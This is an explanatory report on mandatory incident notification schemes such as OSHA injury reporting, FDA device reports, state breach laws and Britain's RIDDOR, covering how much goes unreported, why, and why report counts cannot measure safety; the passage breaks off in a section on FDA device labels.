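# Mandatory incident notification schemes and whether they change safety behaviour

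## What is a mandatory notification scheme, and how could it make anyone safer?

A mandatory incident notification scheme legally requires an organisation to notify a regulator, the people harmed or the public of a defined kind of failure within a set time. In the United States, a company that exposes its customers' personal data has to notify them, an employer whose worker loses a finger has to tell the workplace safety inspectorate, and a manufacturer whose heart pump fails dangerously has to report it to the medical regulator. An event that meets the legal definition is called a reportable event, and the degree of harm or risk at which reporting is required is called the reporting threshold.

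Lawmakers hope such duties will bring learning, so that the same failure does not happen again, and accountability, so that someone answers for it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that systems serving both aims at once are rare, since a firm that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. A report protects people only if someone acts differently because of it.

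### The parts of a scheme

Six choices define a scheme: who must report, which events, to whom, how fast, the penalty for not reporting, and what the recipient does with the report (the follow-up). Wei and Heim use a similar list of seven, which also covers whether reporters can stay anonymous and whether near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, adds the content of the notification, since a regulator can do little with only a date and a company name.

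Three US schemes recur in the research. State laws govern the notification of data breaches, and *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), from the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compares all 51 of them, counting the District of Columbia's. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace inspectorate, collects injury reports under a rule published in the eCFR as *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. For medical devices, *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what firms and hospitals must report to the agency.

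| Scheme | Who reports | Reportable event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Organisations holding personal data | Exposure of the kinds of data the state's law lists | The people affected; in 36 of 51 jurisdictions, also a state agency | 30 to 60 days in 20 jurisdictions; elsewhere wording such as "without unreasonable delay" |
| OSHA injury reports | Employers | Work-related death, in-patient hospital treatment, amputation or loss of an eye | OSHA | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
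| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Death or serious injury that a device may have helped cause; for manufacturers and importers, also malfunctions likely to do so if they recurred | The FDA, the manufacturer or both, depending on reporter and event | 30 days for manufacturers and importers (5 working days for manufacturers in urgent cases); 10 working days for facilities |

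Which incidents must be reported depends heavily on a scheme's detailed rules. Employers do not have to tell OSHA about a worker admitted to hospital only for observation, or about most crashes on public roads. A hospital must report a death that it suspects a medical device caused, but it does not have to report a dangerous malfunction that harmed nobody.

Deadlines vary as much as definitions do. In 2025, California passed a law replacing its old standard, "most expedient time possible", with a 30-day limit. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the change, examined the state's breach notices from 2020 to 2025 for which it knew the dates of both the breach and the notice. It found that only about 10% would have met the new limit. The comparison probably makes companies look somewhat slower than they were, because it counts the weeks or months before anyone noticed the breach. Still,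 the old standard, which had no fixed deadline, clearly left room for long delays.

### Four routes from a report to safer conduct

A report can lead to safer conduct in four ways. The organisation may learn from its own incident, the regulator may use the report to decide where to act, publicity or lawsuits may make failure expensive, and other organisations may learn from the shared record. Each depends on conditions that a duty to report does not create.

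Having to report an incident can make an organisation investigate it instead of just cleaning up and moving on. OSHA widened its reporting rule in 2015 partly for this reason. In *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*, Michaels (2016), then the agency's head, counted 10,388 reports in the first year. For 62% of them, OSHA asked the employer to investigate and propose remedies instead of sending an inspector. After a worker lost a finger at a tuna cannery in American Samoa, the employer designed and installed a better machine guard by the week after the first phone call. In Idaho, a valve cover snapped shut on a truck driver's hand and severed a fingertip. Drivers had long known that the valve was troublesome, so management had lacked a reason to act rather than information about the problem.

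For an organisation to learn this way, someone on the spot has to recognise the event, the inquiry has to look for causes, and its findings have to reach a person with the authority and money to change things. Fear of blame can spoil the inquiry. One employer whose worker had fallen through a roof waited three days to report it. In that time he bought the fall protection that the law required and coached the other workers to say they had always had it. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may write fewer incident records when they expect them to surface in court. Michaels's success stories deserve some caution because an agency picked them to show its own programme at work, and we can't know how many of these employers would have fitted a guard after a maiming anyway.

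Regulators can also use reports to decide where to inspect. Until 2015 OSHA required employers to report only deaths and incidents that put three or more workers in hospital. Michaels wrote that inspectors would often arrive after a death and find a history of serious injuries at the same workplace. Under the wider rule OSHA inspected after about a third of all reports and 58% of amputation reports, and it says that in most of those cases it would not otherwise have learned of the hazard. In one case, inspectors visited a manufacturer after a staffing agency reported the amputation of a worker's finger. The manufacturer had parked forklifts in front of closed doors and switched off the lights to hide a whole production line with exposed machinery.

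Targeting of this kind works only if the reports give a fair picture. Large employers filed most of the first year's reports, and Michaels suspected that many smaller ones did not know of the rule. An inspectorate that relied on reports alone would spend its time on the firms that reported. Targeting also needs staff to read and sort the reports, which can be elaborate work. OSHA's *Consultation Rapid Response Investigation (RRI) Transfer Program (CRT)* (2024), a procedure for its Kansas City region, requires staff to place each report in one of three categories. Outside the most serious category, an employer with no more than 250 workers at the site may choose a free, confidential safety consultation without penalties, provided that it corrects the hazards the consultant finds. If the employer cancels the visit, enforcement begins. Running a scheme also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues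 cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for the compulsory federal scheme for cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

Exposure, by contrast, can influence a firm that has never had an incident. Managers who expect a breach letter to drive away customers or bring a lawsuit have a reason to pay for better security beforehand. This works only if the report becomes public, or at least reaches someone who can sue or take their business elsewhere, and if the expected cost exceeds the price of prevention. US breach laws meet these conditions unevenly. Of the 36 jurisdictions that require notice to a state agency, only 21 run searchable public portals. Individuals can sue over a violation of the notification law in 24 jurisdictions. Most states exempt banks that comply with federal data-security law, and federal bank regulators do not publish the notices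 they receive. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues that such confidentiality shields firms from accountability.

Exposure gives firms a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason not to look for them or report them. Wei and Heim list fear of liability among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting, and they cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of litigation. Penalties for not reporting create the opposite incentive. An employer who failed to report a severe injury used to risk a standard fine of $1,000. OSHA has since raised the maximum to $7,000, and one employer who wilfully failed to report faced $70,000. Each employer can work out whether such fines outweigh the expected cost of an inspection, and the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine.

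Finally, the record can help organisations that have had no incident themselves. Soon after the 2015 rule took effect, staff in OSHA's Atlanta office noticed a run of fingertip amputations among people using food slicers in supermarket delis and restaurants. A single shop would have seen only its own accident. The office sent a letter and a fact sheet on slicer hazards to more than 3,000 locations in eight states. Michaels does not say whether slicer injuries then fell, so the example shows only that the office found a pattern and sent a warning.

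Somebody has to look for patterns in the reports, which have to describe causes in enough detail and in a common format, and the lessons have to reach people who face the same hazard. Wei and Heim point to US cybersecurity as a bad example, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some duplicating others. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a scheme limited to grave injuries would miss most of the incidents it could learn from. But a very low reporting threshold makes the useful reports hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after looking at what comes in.

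### Why report counts cannot measure safety

If a scheme makes people safer, it seems natural to look for a fall in the number of reports. That number, however, is a product of three things:

*reports = events × share recognised × share of those reported*

Someone has to realise that an event meets the legal definition, and then someone has to report it. Underreporting, the gap between the events that happen and those that are reported, can be large. OSHA thought that at least half of severe injuries went unreported in the first year of its scheme.

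Suppose an industry has 1,000 reportable events in a year and staff report half of them, so the regulator receives 500 reports. Some years later there are 800 events and staff report 80% of them, which makes 640 reports. Reports have risen by 28% while events have fallen by 20%. This can happen without staff becoming more honest. If they at first recognised five in eight events and reported four-fifths of those, they reported half of all events. If training then enables them to recognise every event, and they still report four-fifths of the events they recognise, the share rises to 80%.

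Reports can also fall while safety gets worse. If events rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while the share reported drops from 50% to 30%, the regulator receives 360 reports instead of 500, a fall of 28%. Unless the regulator knows the share reported in each period, it cannot tell from a rise or fall in reports whether safety has improved or worsened.

Notification schemes make this worse because they directly change the shares. Training, publicity and bigger fines all aim to raise them, so a scheme that is working well in its first years should produce more reports. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect. When OSHA moved from three hospitalised workers to one, reports were bound to increase even if no more people were hurt.

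The FDA publishes medical device reports in a database, and its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use them to work out how often devices cause harm, to follow changes over time or to compare one device with another. The agency describes the database as passive surveillance, meaning that it waits for reports and does not search medical records for harm. One reason for the warning is underreporting. Another is that a report does not prove that the device caused the injury, so treating each report as one real event, as the formula above does, is already a generous assumption. The agency also does not know how often doctors and patients use each device, so the database cannot distinguish fifty failures among a thousand implants from fifty among a million.

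Testing whether a scheme works therefore requires an outcome measured independently of the reports, such as deaths in a national register or injury claims to insurers. OSHA relied partly on state workers' compensation claims to estimate how many injuries employers were leaving out. For data breaches, Wei and Heim describe work by Kesari (2023) that used consumers' complaints of identity theft. These complaints are useful because companies do not file them, but a breach letter may prompt people to check their accounts and complain about fraud they would otherwise have missed. Those extra complaints would hide some of a law's benefit.

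### Comparing places that adopted at different dates

Even an independent outcome can improve for reasons unrelated to a notification law. Deaths at work might have fallen because machines improved, or identity thefts because banks got better at spotting fraud. Researchers can get some idea of what would have happened without a law by comparing places that adopted one at different times. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, California enacted the first state breach notification law in 2002 and Alabama the last in 2018. For some fifteen years, therefore, some states had such a law while others did not.

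A staggered-adoption study uses that gap. For example, over a few years, identity thefts might fall from 100 to 85 per 100,000 residents in a state that passes a law, and from 100 to 95 in a state without one. The second state's drop of 5 stands in for what would have happened anyway, and the remaining 10 is the estimated effect of the law. The researcher repeats the comparison for each adoption date and averages the results. Because the method compares changes, it does not matter if one state always had more identity theft than the other, and a nationwide shock, such as a recession, largely cancels out.

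The main weakness is the assumption that the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. Places that adopt early may differ in other ways. A legislature may act because of a recent string of terrible breaches, and numbers tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever lawmakers do. Or it may pass the breach law along with tougher fraud enforcement, and the estimate then includes the effects of both. Researchers usually check whether adopting and waiting states followed similar trends beforehand. Similar trends are reassuring, but they cannot rule out the effect of something else that changed in the same year as the law.

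Spillover between states also biases the estimate, usually towards zero. A national retailer that tightens its security because of California's law also protects its customers in Alabama, so the comparison state has received part of the treatment. The method has nothing to compare when a rule begins everywhere at once. OSHA's 2015 rule took effect on a single day in all the states where the federal agency runs inspections, so measuring its effect on injuries requires a different comparison, such as one between employers the new duty affected heavily and those it barely affected.

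## How many reportable events go unreported, and why?

Researchers estimate what share of events goes unreported by comparing a regulator's reports with an independent record of the same events. Workplace injuries suit this method best because serious ones also appear in hospital files, insurance claims and surveys, so most of the evidence concerns them.

### Comparing reports with another record

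The crudest measure of underreporting is whether employers file at all. Since 2017 OSHA has required many workplaces to send in a yearly summary of their injuries, even if nobody got hurt. The rule covers most sites with 250 or more employees, and sites with 20 to 249 in industries such as manufacturing and nursing care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used Census Bureau counts of businesses by size and industry to estimate how many sites had to file. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) found that employers had filed 2016 summaries for 35% of those sites, 2017 summaries for 42% and 2018 summaries for 46%.

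These percentages are rough. GAO excluded about 27% of the summaries OSHA received, some because the site had no duty to file and others for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Counting every summary excluded for technical reasons would have raised the three-year average from 41% to about 48%. A missing summary also doesn't necessarily mean an injury went unreported, since sites without injuries had to file too. But OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces for full inspections, and it had none for more than half of the sites.

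The best figures on whether employers report particular injuries come from Michigan. All 134 hospitals there must send the state their records of patients admitted with work injuries. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched those records with the reports employers made under the 24-hour rule between 2016 and 2018. They compared the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury, and left out car crashes and the self-employed.

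The two lists together held 2,887 workers. Hospitals had recorded 2,238 of them and employers had reported 1,260, with 611 on both lists. Employers had therefore reported 43.6% of the known cases, which is consistent with OSHA's guess that at least half of severe injuries went unreported in the first year of its scheme. The share reported rose from 42% in 2016 to 45% in 2018, but the increase could be due to chance.

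Reporting rates varied by employer size, industry and type of case. Employers with 250 or more staff reported 68% of their cases, while those with ten or fewer reported 33%. The rate was 65% in manufacturing, 38% in construction, and only 8% in farming, forestry and fishing. Employers were less likely to report head injuries than other injuries, and more likely to report cases in which the worker stayed in hospital longer. Employers' reports alone would have made farming look much safer than it is.

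Even 43.6% makes employers' reporting look better than it was, because it leaves out every worker missing from both lists. The hospital list lacked 649 workers whom employers had reported. Hospitals found most cases by looking for patients whose bill went to workers' compensation, the state-regulated insurance that pays for injured workers' treatment and lost wages, so they could miss cases billed to another insurer.

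### Estimating what both lists miss

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events are missing from both of two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, then catch some more and see how many of the second catch carry a mark.

Suppose source A holds 400 events, source B holds 300, and 200 events are in both. A holds 200 of B's 300 events, or 67%. If A is equally good at picking up events that B missed, then A's 400 events are 67% of the total, which must be 600. The general formula is:

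*total = A × B ÷ number in both*

Here 400 × 300 ÷ 200 = 600. The two lists together hold 500 different events, so about 100 are on neither.

The same calculation with the Michigan figures is 1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611, or about 4,600 workers. About 1,700 of them would be on neither list, and employers would have reported 27% of all cases rather than 44%.

That estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This is often false, because severe injuries are more likely than minor ones to be recorded on any list. Suppose 1,000 injuries happen, 300 severe and 700 minor, and each source picks up 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the minor ones. Each list then holds 270 severe and 70 minor injuries, or 340 in all. The lists share 243 severe and 7 minor injuries, or 250 in all. The formula gives 340 ×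 340 ÷ 250, or about 462 injuries, which is less than half the true number. Each source therefore appears to hold 74% of the injuries when it actually holds 34%.

Researchers can reduce this error by estimating each group separately. In the example, the estimates are 270 × 270 ÷ 243 = 300 severe injuries and 70 × 70 ÷ 7 = 700 minor ones, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. But this works only for differences that someone has recorded, and a worker's fear of the boss is harder to record than the severity of an injury.

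The estimate can also be too high. If firms that report to the regulator tend to settle with workers privately instead of claiming on their insurance, fewer events will appear on both lists than the formula assumes. With 600 real events, lists of 400 and 300 might share only 100, and the formula would then give 1,200.

In Michigan the overlap is probably too large, because an employer careful enough to file a compensation claim is probably also more likely to report to OSHA, and hospitals relied mostly on compensation to find their cases. If so, the true total is above 4,600. Any match the researchers missed because of a misspelt name or an unfamiliar company name would push the estimate up, though Reilly and colleagues allowed for such errors when they compared the records. The 27% is therefore a rough figure, but employers can't have reported much more than 44%.

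In Sweden, a worker tells the employer about an injury, and the employer must report it to a national register. Many workers can also claim directly, through an online form, from an insurer owned by employers' organisations and trade unions. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared 2013 records from the two sources, which covered much of the country's workforce. Of the insurer's 44,075 injuries, 31,189 were also in the national register, which implies that the register held about 71% of all injuries.

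The researchers were mainly interested in people in insecure, badly paid work. They estimated that 22.6% of these workers' injuries were on neither list, against 15% for workers in standard jobs. Severity made a bigger difference, with an estimated 18% of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care missing from both lists, compared with 3% of those that led to a hospital stay. Adjusting for sex, age and country of birth barely changed the results. But both lists depend on workers reporting their injuries, first to the employer and then to the insurer. Workers too frightened to do one may well do neither, so the method probably underestimates underreporting among insecure workers. The researchers also had to leave out the self-employed and firms with fewer than ten employees.

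*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* tests the method in Norway. It compares estimates from two registers of deaths at work with the number of deaths found by searching four registers, and the results agree. This is reassuring, but the agreement may not extend to less serious injuries, such as broken wrists, because deaths are the hardest events to hide.

### Compensation claims, surveys and audits

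Few places have a hospital list like Michigan's, so American researchers have more often matched compensation claims with a national Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey, in which a sample of employers copy out their injury logs. In a 2014 review for the BLS, William Wiatrowski reported that such studies had found the survey missed between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method. Other researchers thought the gap was small.

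The range is so wide partly because the two records count different things. In some states, workers can be compensated for an injury while preparing their own lunch at work, though it doesn't belong on the OSHA log, while horseplay injuries must be logged but may not be compensated. Many states start paying only after a worker has been off for three or five days, and the survey, at the time of those studies, gave details only of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. In some studies, this left no more than about a quarter of the survey's cases to match. The survey also samples single sites, while compensation records cover whole firms, so researchers often had to guess which site a claim came from.

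Some employers also told BLS interviewers that they filled in the log with whatever appeared on compensation reports, although the rules for the two differ. Wiatrowski saw this as a sign that the survey and the claims might be too closely correlated. Capture-recapture assumes that the two sources are independent, and this kind of correlation makes its estimate of the total too low. One estimate from six states, cited in *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments*, is that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that led to lost working time, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. If employers used the same rules for both, the 69,000 is the figure most likely to be too low.

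Researchers can avoid relying on employers by asking workers directly. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) used a general health survey in Washington State, partly because it also covers workers' health and habits, on which employers' records contain little information. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies that asked workers about their own reporting. Across these studies, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to management or claimed compensation.

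The two ends of that range come from very different questions. The 20% figure comes from carpentry apprentices asked about any injury in their working lives, while the 91% is the share of nursing-home staff with low back pain in the past three months who had not claimed for it. Much of that back pain would never have met a legal definition of a reportable event. In one of the reviewed studies, which followed Michigan workers whose doctors had identified work-related pain, severity made a large difference. Overall, 68% made no claim. Among those who missed more than seven days in a row, the share was lower, but 27% still went without wages they may have been entitled to.

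Inspectors can also audit an employer's records, but they are likely to find only injuries that the employer wrote down somewhere. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reports that OSHA audited about 250 sites a year, out of some 130,000 in dangerous industries. A contractor who analysed the results put the accuracy of the injury logs above 90%, but the inspectors had worked mainly from the employer's own documents, such as medical files and absence records. Interviews with workers were the only outside check, and inspectors held them in about half of 753 audits. By then roughly two years had passed since the injuries, and many of the workers had left. The audits also covered different workplaces from the matching studies, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

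### Medical devices and data breaches

Nobody has a hospital list of device failures, so researchers have studied the narrower question of how often manufacturers miss the FDA's 30-day reporting deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers all 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA's database between September 2019 and December 2022. It compares the date each firm said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

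| When the report reached the FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the firm gave no valid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release for the journal that published the study, opens with a figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but the number known to be late is 600,497. Firms did not give valid dates for the rest, so it is impossible to tell whether those were late. Everhart suggested in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that the FDA should make the date compulsory.

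The late reports concerned 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions. Firms were late less often with reports of deaths (7%) than with reports of malfunctions (14%). But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. The late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, about 42,000, all of which reached the FDA in the month the company recalled the device. Other reports on the same monitor had been arriving on time throughout the period.

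A Becton Dickinson spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company had not held back customers' complaints. He said that after an FDA inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating back to 2018 and reported what it found. If that is right, the company had the events on file for up to two years without treating them as reportable, and might never have reported them without the inspection. Everhart and colleagues acknowledge that some delays may reflect the time it takes to verify an event and others may come from firms knowingly withholding information, but their data cannot distinguish the two.

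The study covers only reports that eventually arrived, so it cannot show what share of failures nobody reported. Surveys of health professionals suggest that this share is large. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys in which about 45% of respondents had come across harm or a near miss involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of them. Even if everyone who had reported a problem was among those who had seen one, more than half of those who had seen one had never reported any. In the United States, doctors and nurses do not usually have a legal duty to report, but hospitals and manufacturers depend on them to learn that something went wrong.

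Unreported data breaches are even harder to count than unreported injuries, because a company may never notice that a thief has copied its customer database. Customers who suffer fraud as a result can rarely tell which of the many firms holding their details lost them. There is no obvious equivalent of hospital records to compare breach notices against, so the share of breaches that firms report is unknown. An estimate would need a source that firms do not control, such as stolen data offered for sale, but this would miss the data that criminals do not sell.

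### Why events go unreported

Many employers do not know the rule or misunderstand it. In Michigan, employers sent OSHA 1,260 valid reports and 257 about events the rule did not cover, including heart attacks, car crashes and emergency department visits without an overnight stay. About one report in six therefore came from an employer who was trying to comply but got the rule wrong. OSHA officials also told GAO that about a quarter of the annual summaries they received came from workplaces that had no duty to file. The officials thought that some employers who should have filed had never heard of the requirement or wrongly believed they were exempt.

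Staff who work further from the regulator may know almost nothing about the reporting scheme. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that only 2% of intensive-care nurses at one Saudi hospital could name the national system for reporting device failures, although two-thirds had experienced technical faults or errors in using a device. One hospital is weak evidence about others, but the Saudi regulator received only 114 reports from the whole country in 2017.

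Even employers who know the rule may doubt that an injury counts, because it has to be work-related and that is often open to argument. Carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve in the wrist, can take years to develop, and employers may treat a flare-up as a continuation of an old case. In one state, the BLS survey picked up at most half of carpal tunnel cases, compared with up to three-quarters of amputations. Many employers also told the BLS that they were unsure who had to record injuries to contract workers. An employer should log these injuries if it supervises the workers' daily work, but the agency that supplied the workers handles their compensation.

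Such doubts explain much less when a worker falls from a roof and spends three nights in hospital. Reilly and colleagues thought an employer would very rarely be unaware that such an injury had happened at work. They attributed the missing reports to ignorance of the rule, oversight or deliberate disregard. Some employers may also have filed a compensation claim or recorded the injury in their own log and assumed that was enough.

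An employer can't report an injury until the worker mentions it, and many workers are afraid to. For its 2009 report, GAO surveyed a random sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurses who specialise in treating work injuries. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury, and two-thirds knew of workplaces that required a drug test after any reported injury, even if nobody suspected drugs. In the studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed, workers gave similar reasons for not reporting, along with the time and trouble it took and the belief that pain was part of the job. Carpentry apprentices reported less where employers disciplined people who got hurt.

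Bonuses can discourage reporting even without threats. Some employers reward a whole team for going months without a recordable injury, so a worker who reports one loses the bonus for colleagues too. Half of the practitioners in GAO's survey knew of such schemes where their patients worked. More than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes didn't report injuries because of them, although 72% also thought that the schemes encouraged people to work safely. Among practitioners whom workers had pressed to play down an injury, 61% knew of such schemes, compared with 41% of the others.

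That difference fits the theory but does not prove it, because workplaces that offer bonuses may be more dangerous or differ in other ways. Kyung and colleagues list rewards for avoiding injury among the factors associated with more reporting in the study of carpentry apprentices, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The evidence that punishment discourages workers from reporting is stronger than the evidence that rewards do.

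Employers also have reasons to keep the count low, since more injuries can raise their insurance premiums and, in industries such as construction, a high injury rate can lose them contracts. The log includes only injuries that need more than first aid, so some managers try to influence the treatment. More than a third of the practitioners GAO surveyed said that managers or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until someone agreed to certify that first aid was enough. The survey shows that this pressure is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many injuries went unrecorded as a result. When asked, 15% thought the pressure had a major impact on the accuracy of the records.

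### When silence costs less than reporting

Consider an employer who knows the rule, recognises the event and is interested only in money. Such an employer reports only if

*cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment*

Suppose reporting a broken leg costs an employer $2,000 in staff time, legal advice and the added risk of an inspection, and the fine for not reporting is $7,000, the maximum Michaels gave for an ordinary failure to report. The employer then saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 29%.

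The Michigan study allows a rough estimate of the actual chance of being cited for not reporting. Inspectors visited 130 of the 1,627 workplaces whose injuries appeared only in the hospital records, and the state cited about 103 of those employers for failing to report. That is about 6% of the 1,627, which makes the expected fine $420. To make reporting worthwhile, the fine would have to rise to about $33,000, or the cost of reporting would have to fall below $420. The confidential, penalty-free consultations that OSHA offers smaller employers in its Kansas City region take the second approach. The chance of being cited is probably lower than 6% in most other states, because their inspectors have no hospital list and rely on complaints, newspaper stories and similar sources.

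Reporting attracts inspectors. They visited 27% of the Michigan workplaces whose employers had reported an injury, more than three times the rate for workplaces whose employers had not. Part of that gap may have other causes, since the state inspected only where it saw a hazard that the employer could fix, and hospital records reached it months after the injury. Still, an employer deciding whether to report would be right to expect a higher chance of inspection.

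GAO saw the same problem with the annual summaries. For 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might have failed to file. It sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them, saying it could not afford more. Between December 2017 and September 2019, it cited 255 employers for not filing, roughly one for every 860 suspected non-filers identified for 2019. A workplace that filed and reported many injuries could end up on OSHA's list for a full inspection, but OSHA put only 750 of the almost 239,000 suspected non-filers in the first year on that list. GAO concluded that employers had an incentive not to file.

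A 2012 court decision reduced the chance that an employer would be caught leaving an injury off its log. OSHA had treated the omission as a violation that continued for the five years in which the employer had to keep the log, so it could cite the employer up to about five and a half years after the injury. In a case brought by a construction firm named Volks, a federal appeals court ruled that the violation happens once, when the deadline for recording the injury passes. OSHA then has six months to issue a citation. The inspection has to be finished within those six months, so an inspector who finds a four-month-old omission and needs three months to complete the case is too late.

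The ruling cut the time limit for discovering and citing a missing entry by a factor of eleven, from five and a half years to six months. OSHA inspected 33,393 of the roughly 8 million workplaces under its authority in the 2019 fiscal year, or about 0.4%. If it chose them at random, the chance of an inspector arriving in time would fall from about 2.3% to 0.2%. With a $7,000 fine, the expected penalty would fall from about $160 to $15. Inspectors go first to places with deaths, severe injuries or complaints, so the real figures are higher for dangerous workplaces, but the time limit shrank by the same proportion there.

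Citations fell after the ruling, as the argument predicts. GAO counted 35,751 record-keeping violations that OSHA cited between the 2005 and 2019 fiscal years. About 65% came before the ruling and 35% after it, although the two periods were equally long. Inspections that found five or more such violations fell from 454 to 29. Staff in all seven OSHA offices that GAO interviewed attributed the fall to the ruling. The ruling may not explain all of it, however. From 2009 to 2012 OSHA ran a special campaign against bad record-keeping, and the number of inspections that found a violation peaked in the 2010 fiscal year, so some of the fall would have come anyway when the campaign ended. OSHA tried to restore the position before the ruling with a new rule in 2016, but Congress struck it down the following year.

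After OSHA's wider reporting rule took effect in January 2015, citations for failing to report severe injuries rose by almost 400% within a year. Inspections that found at least one record-keeping violation rose from 971 to 1,480. Inspectors in several offices said they were more likely to cite an unreported severe injury than a mistake on a form. But the rule had created many new ways to break the law, so the increase does not show that employers became worse at reporting. The fall in citations after 2012 does not show that they had become better, either.

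Citation counts are therefore as hard to interpret as report counts. The size of the expected fine also explains only part of the underreporting. Large employers in Michigan reported 68% of their cases even though the expected fine was small, perhaps because they had safety staff who knew the rule and followed it without weighing the odds of a fine. A higher fine has no effect on an employer who has never heard of the duty to report. Filing of the annual summaries rose by eleven percentage points in two years while OSHA issued hardly any citations, which seems to reflect employers getting used to a new requirement more than fear of being cited. Michigan had publicised the 24-hour rule through press releases, emails and a large annual safety conference, but reporting there barely changed.

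## How does the definition of a reportable event change what gets reported?

When lawmakers narrow the definition of a reportable event, some injuries drop out of the statistics even if every employer obeys the law. On 6 April 2012, Britain changed its Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) so that employers had to report injuries that kept a worker from normal duties for more than seven days, rather than more than three. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which runs the scheme, expected around 30,000 fewer reports a year, a drop of about 30%, according to Personnel Today's *RIDDOR changes will have a positive effect, says HSE* (2012). HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* puts the actual drop in this class of report at around 29%.

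HSE could forecast the fall so well because it needed only a count of injuries that kept people off work for four to seven days, and workers report their time off in the national Labour Force Survey. The forecast did not depend on any change in safety. Reports of major injuries, a separate list of more serious harm, showed no visible change.

In October 2013 the British government replaced its list of "major" injuries with a list of "specified" ones, which left out some dislocations and overnight hospital stays. Reports in this top category fell by about 10%. Some of the removed injuries still kept people off work for over a week, so employers reported them in the lower category, where reports rose slightly. The change made British injuries look less severe in the statistics. Fifteen months later, OSHA widened the US rule for much the same injuries.

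A new form can have a similar effect. When HSE moved nearly all reporting online in 2011, it gave employers drop-down lists. The law stayed the same, but HSE warns that some of the coding and definitions may not match those of the old system.

The main American injury statistics have a break in 2002, when OSHA changed the rules for the injury logs that supply the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. Before then, employers logged every work-related illness, however slight, and counted lost time in working days. Afterwards, they logged only illnesses that met the same severity tests as injuries, and counted lost time in calendar days. Recorded illnesses could therefore fall while recorded absences grew longer, without any change in workers' health.

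Stricter laws can raise the numbers just as sharply. In Türkiye, recorded work injuries fell from 948 to 627 per 100,000 between 2007 and 2012. After a new safety law that year, they rose to 2,864 by 2019, and *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* puts the immediate jump at 584 per 100,000. The analysis has no comparison country, so it cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes at the time. But most of the rise is probably injuries that would previously have gone unrecorded, since Turkish workplaces are very unlikely to have become four times as dangerous in seven years.

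### Labels that hide severity

Schemes also sort the events they receive, and the labels can mislead even when every report has arrived. *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* sets out the three main labels in the FDA's device database. "Death" means the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, or the cause of death is unknown. "Injury" covers life-threatening events that do permanent damage, or that need treatment to prevent it. "Malfunction" means the device did not perform as specified.

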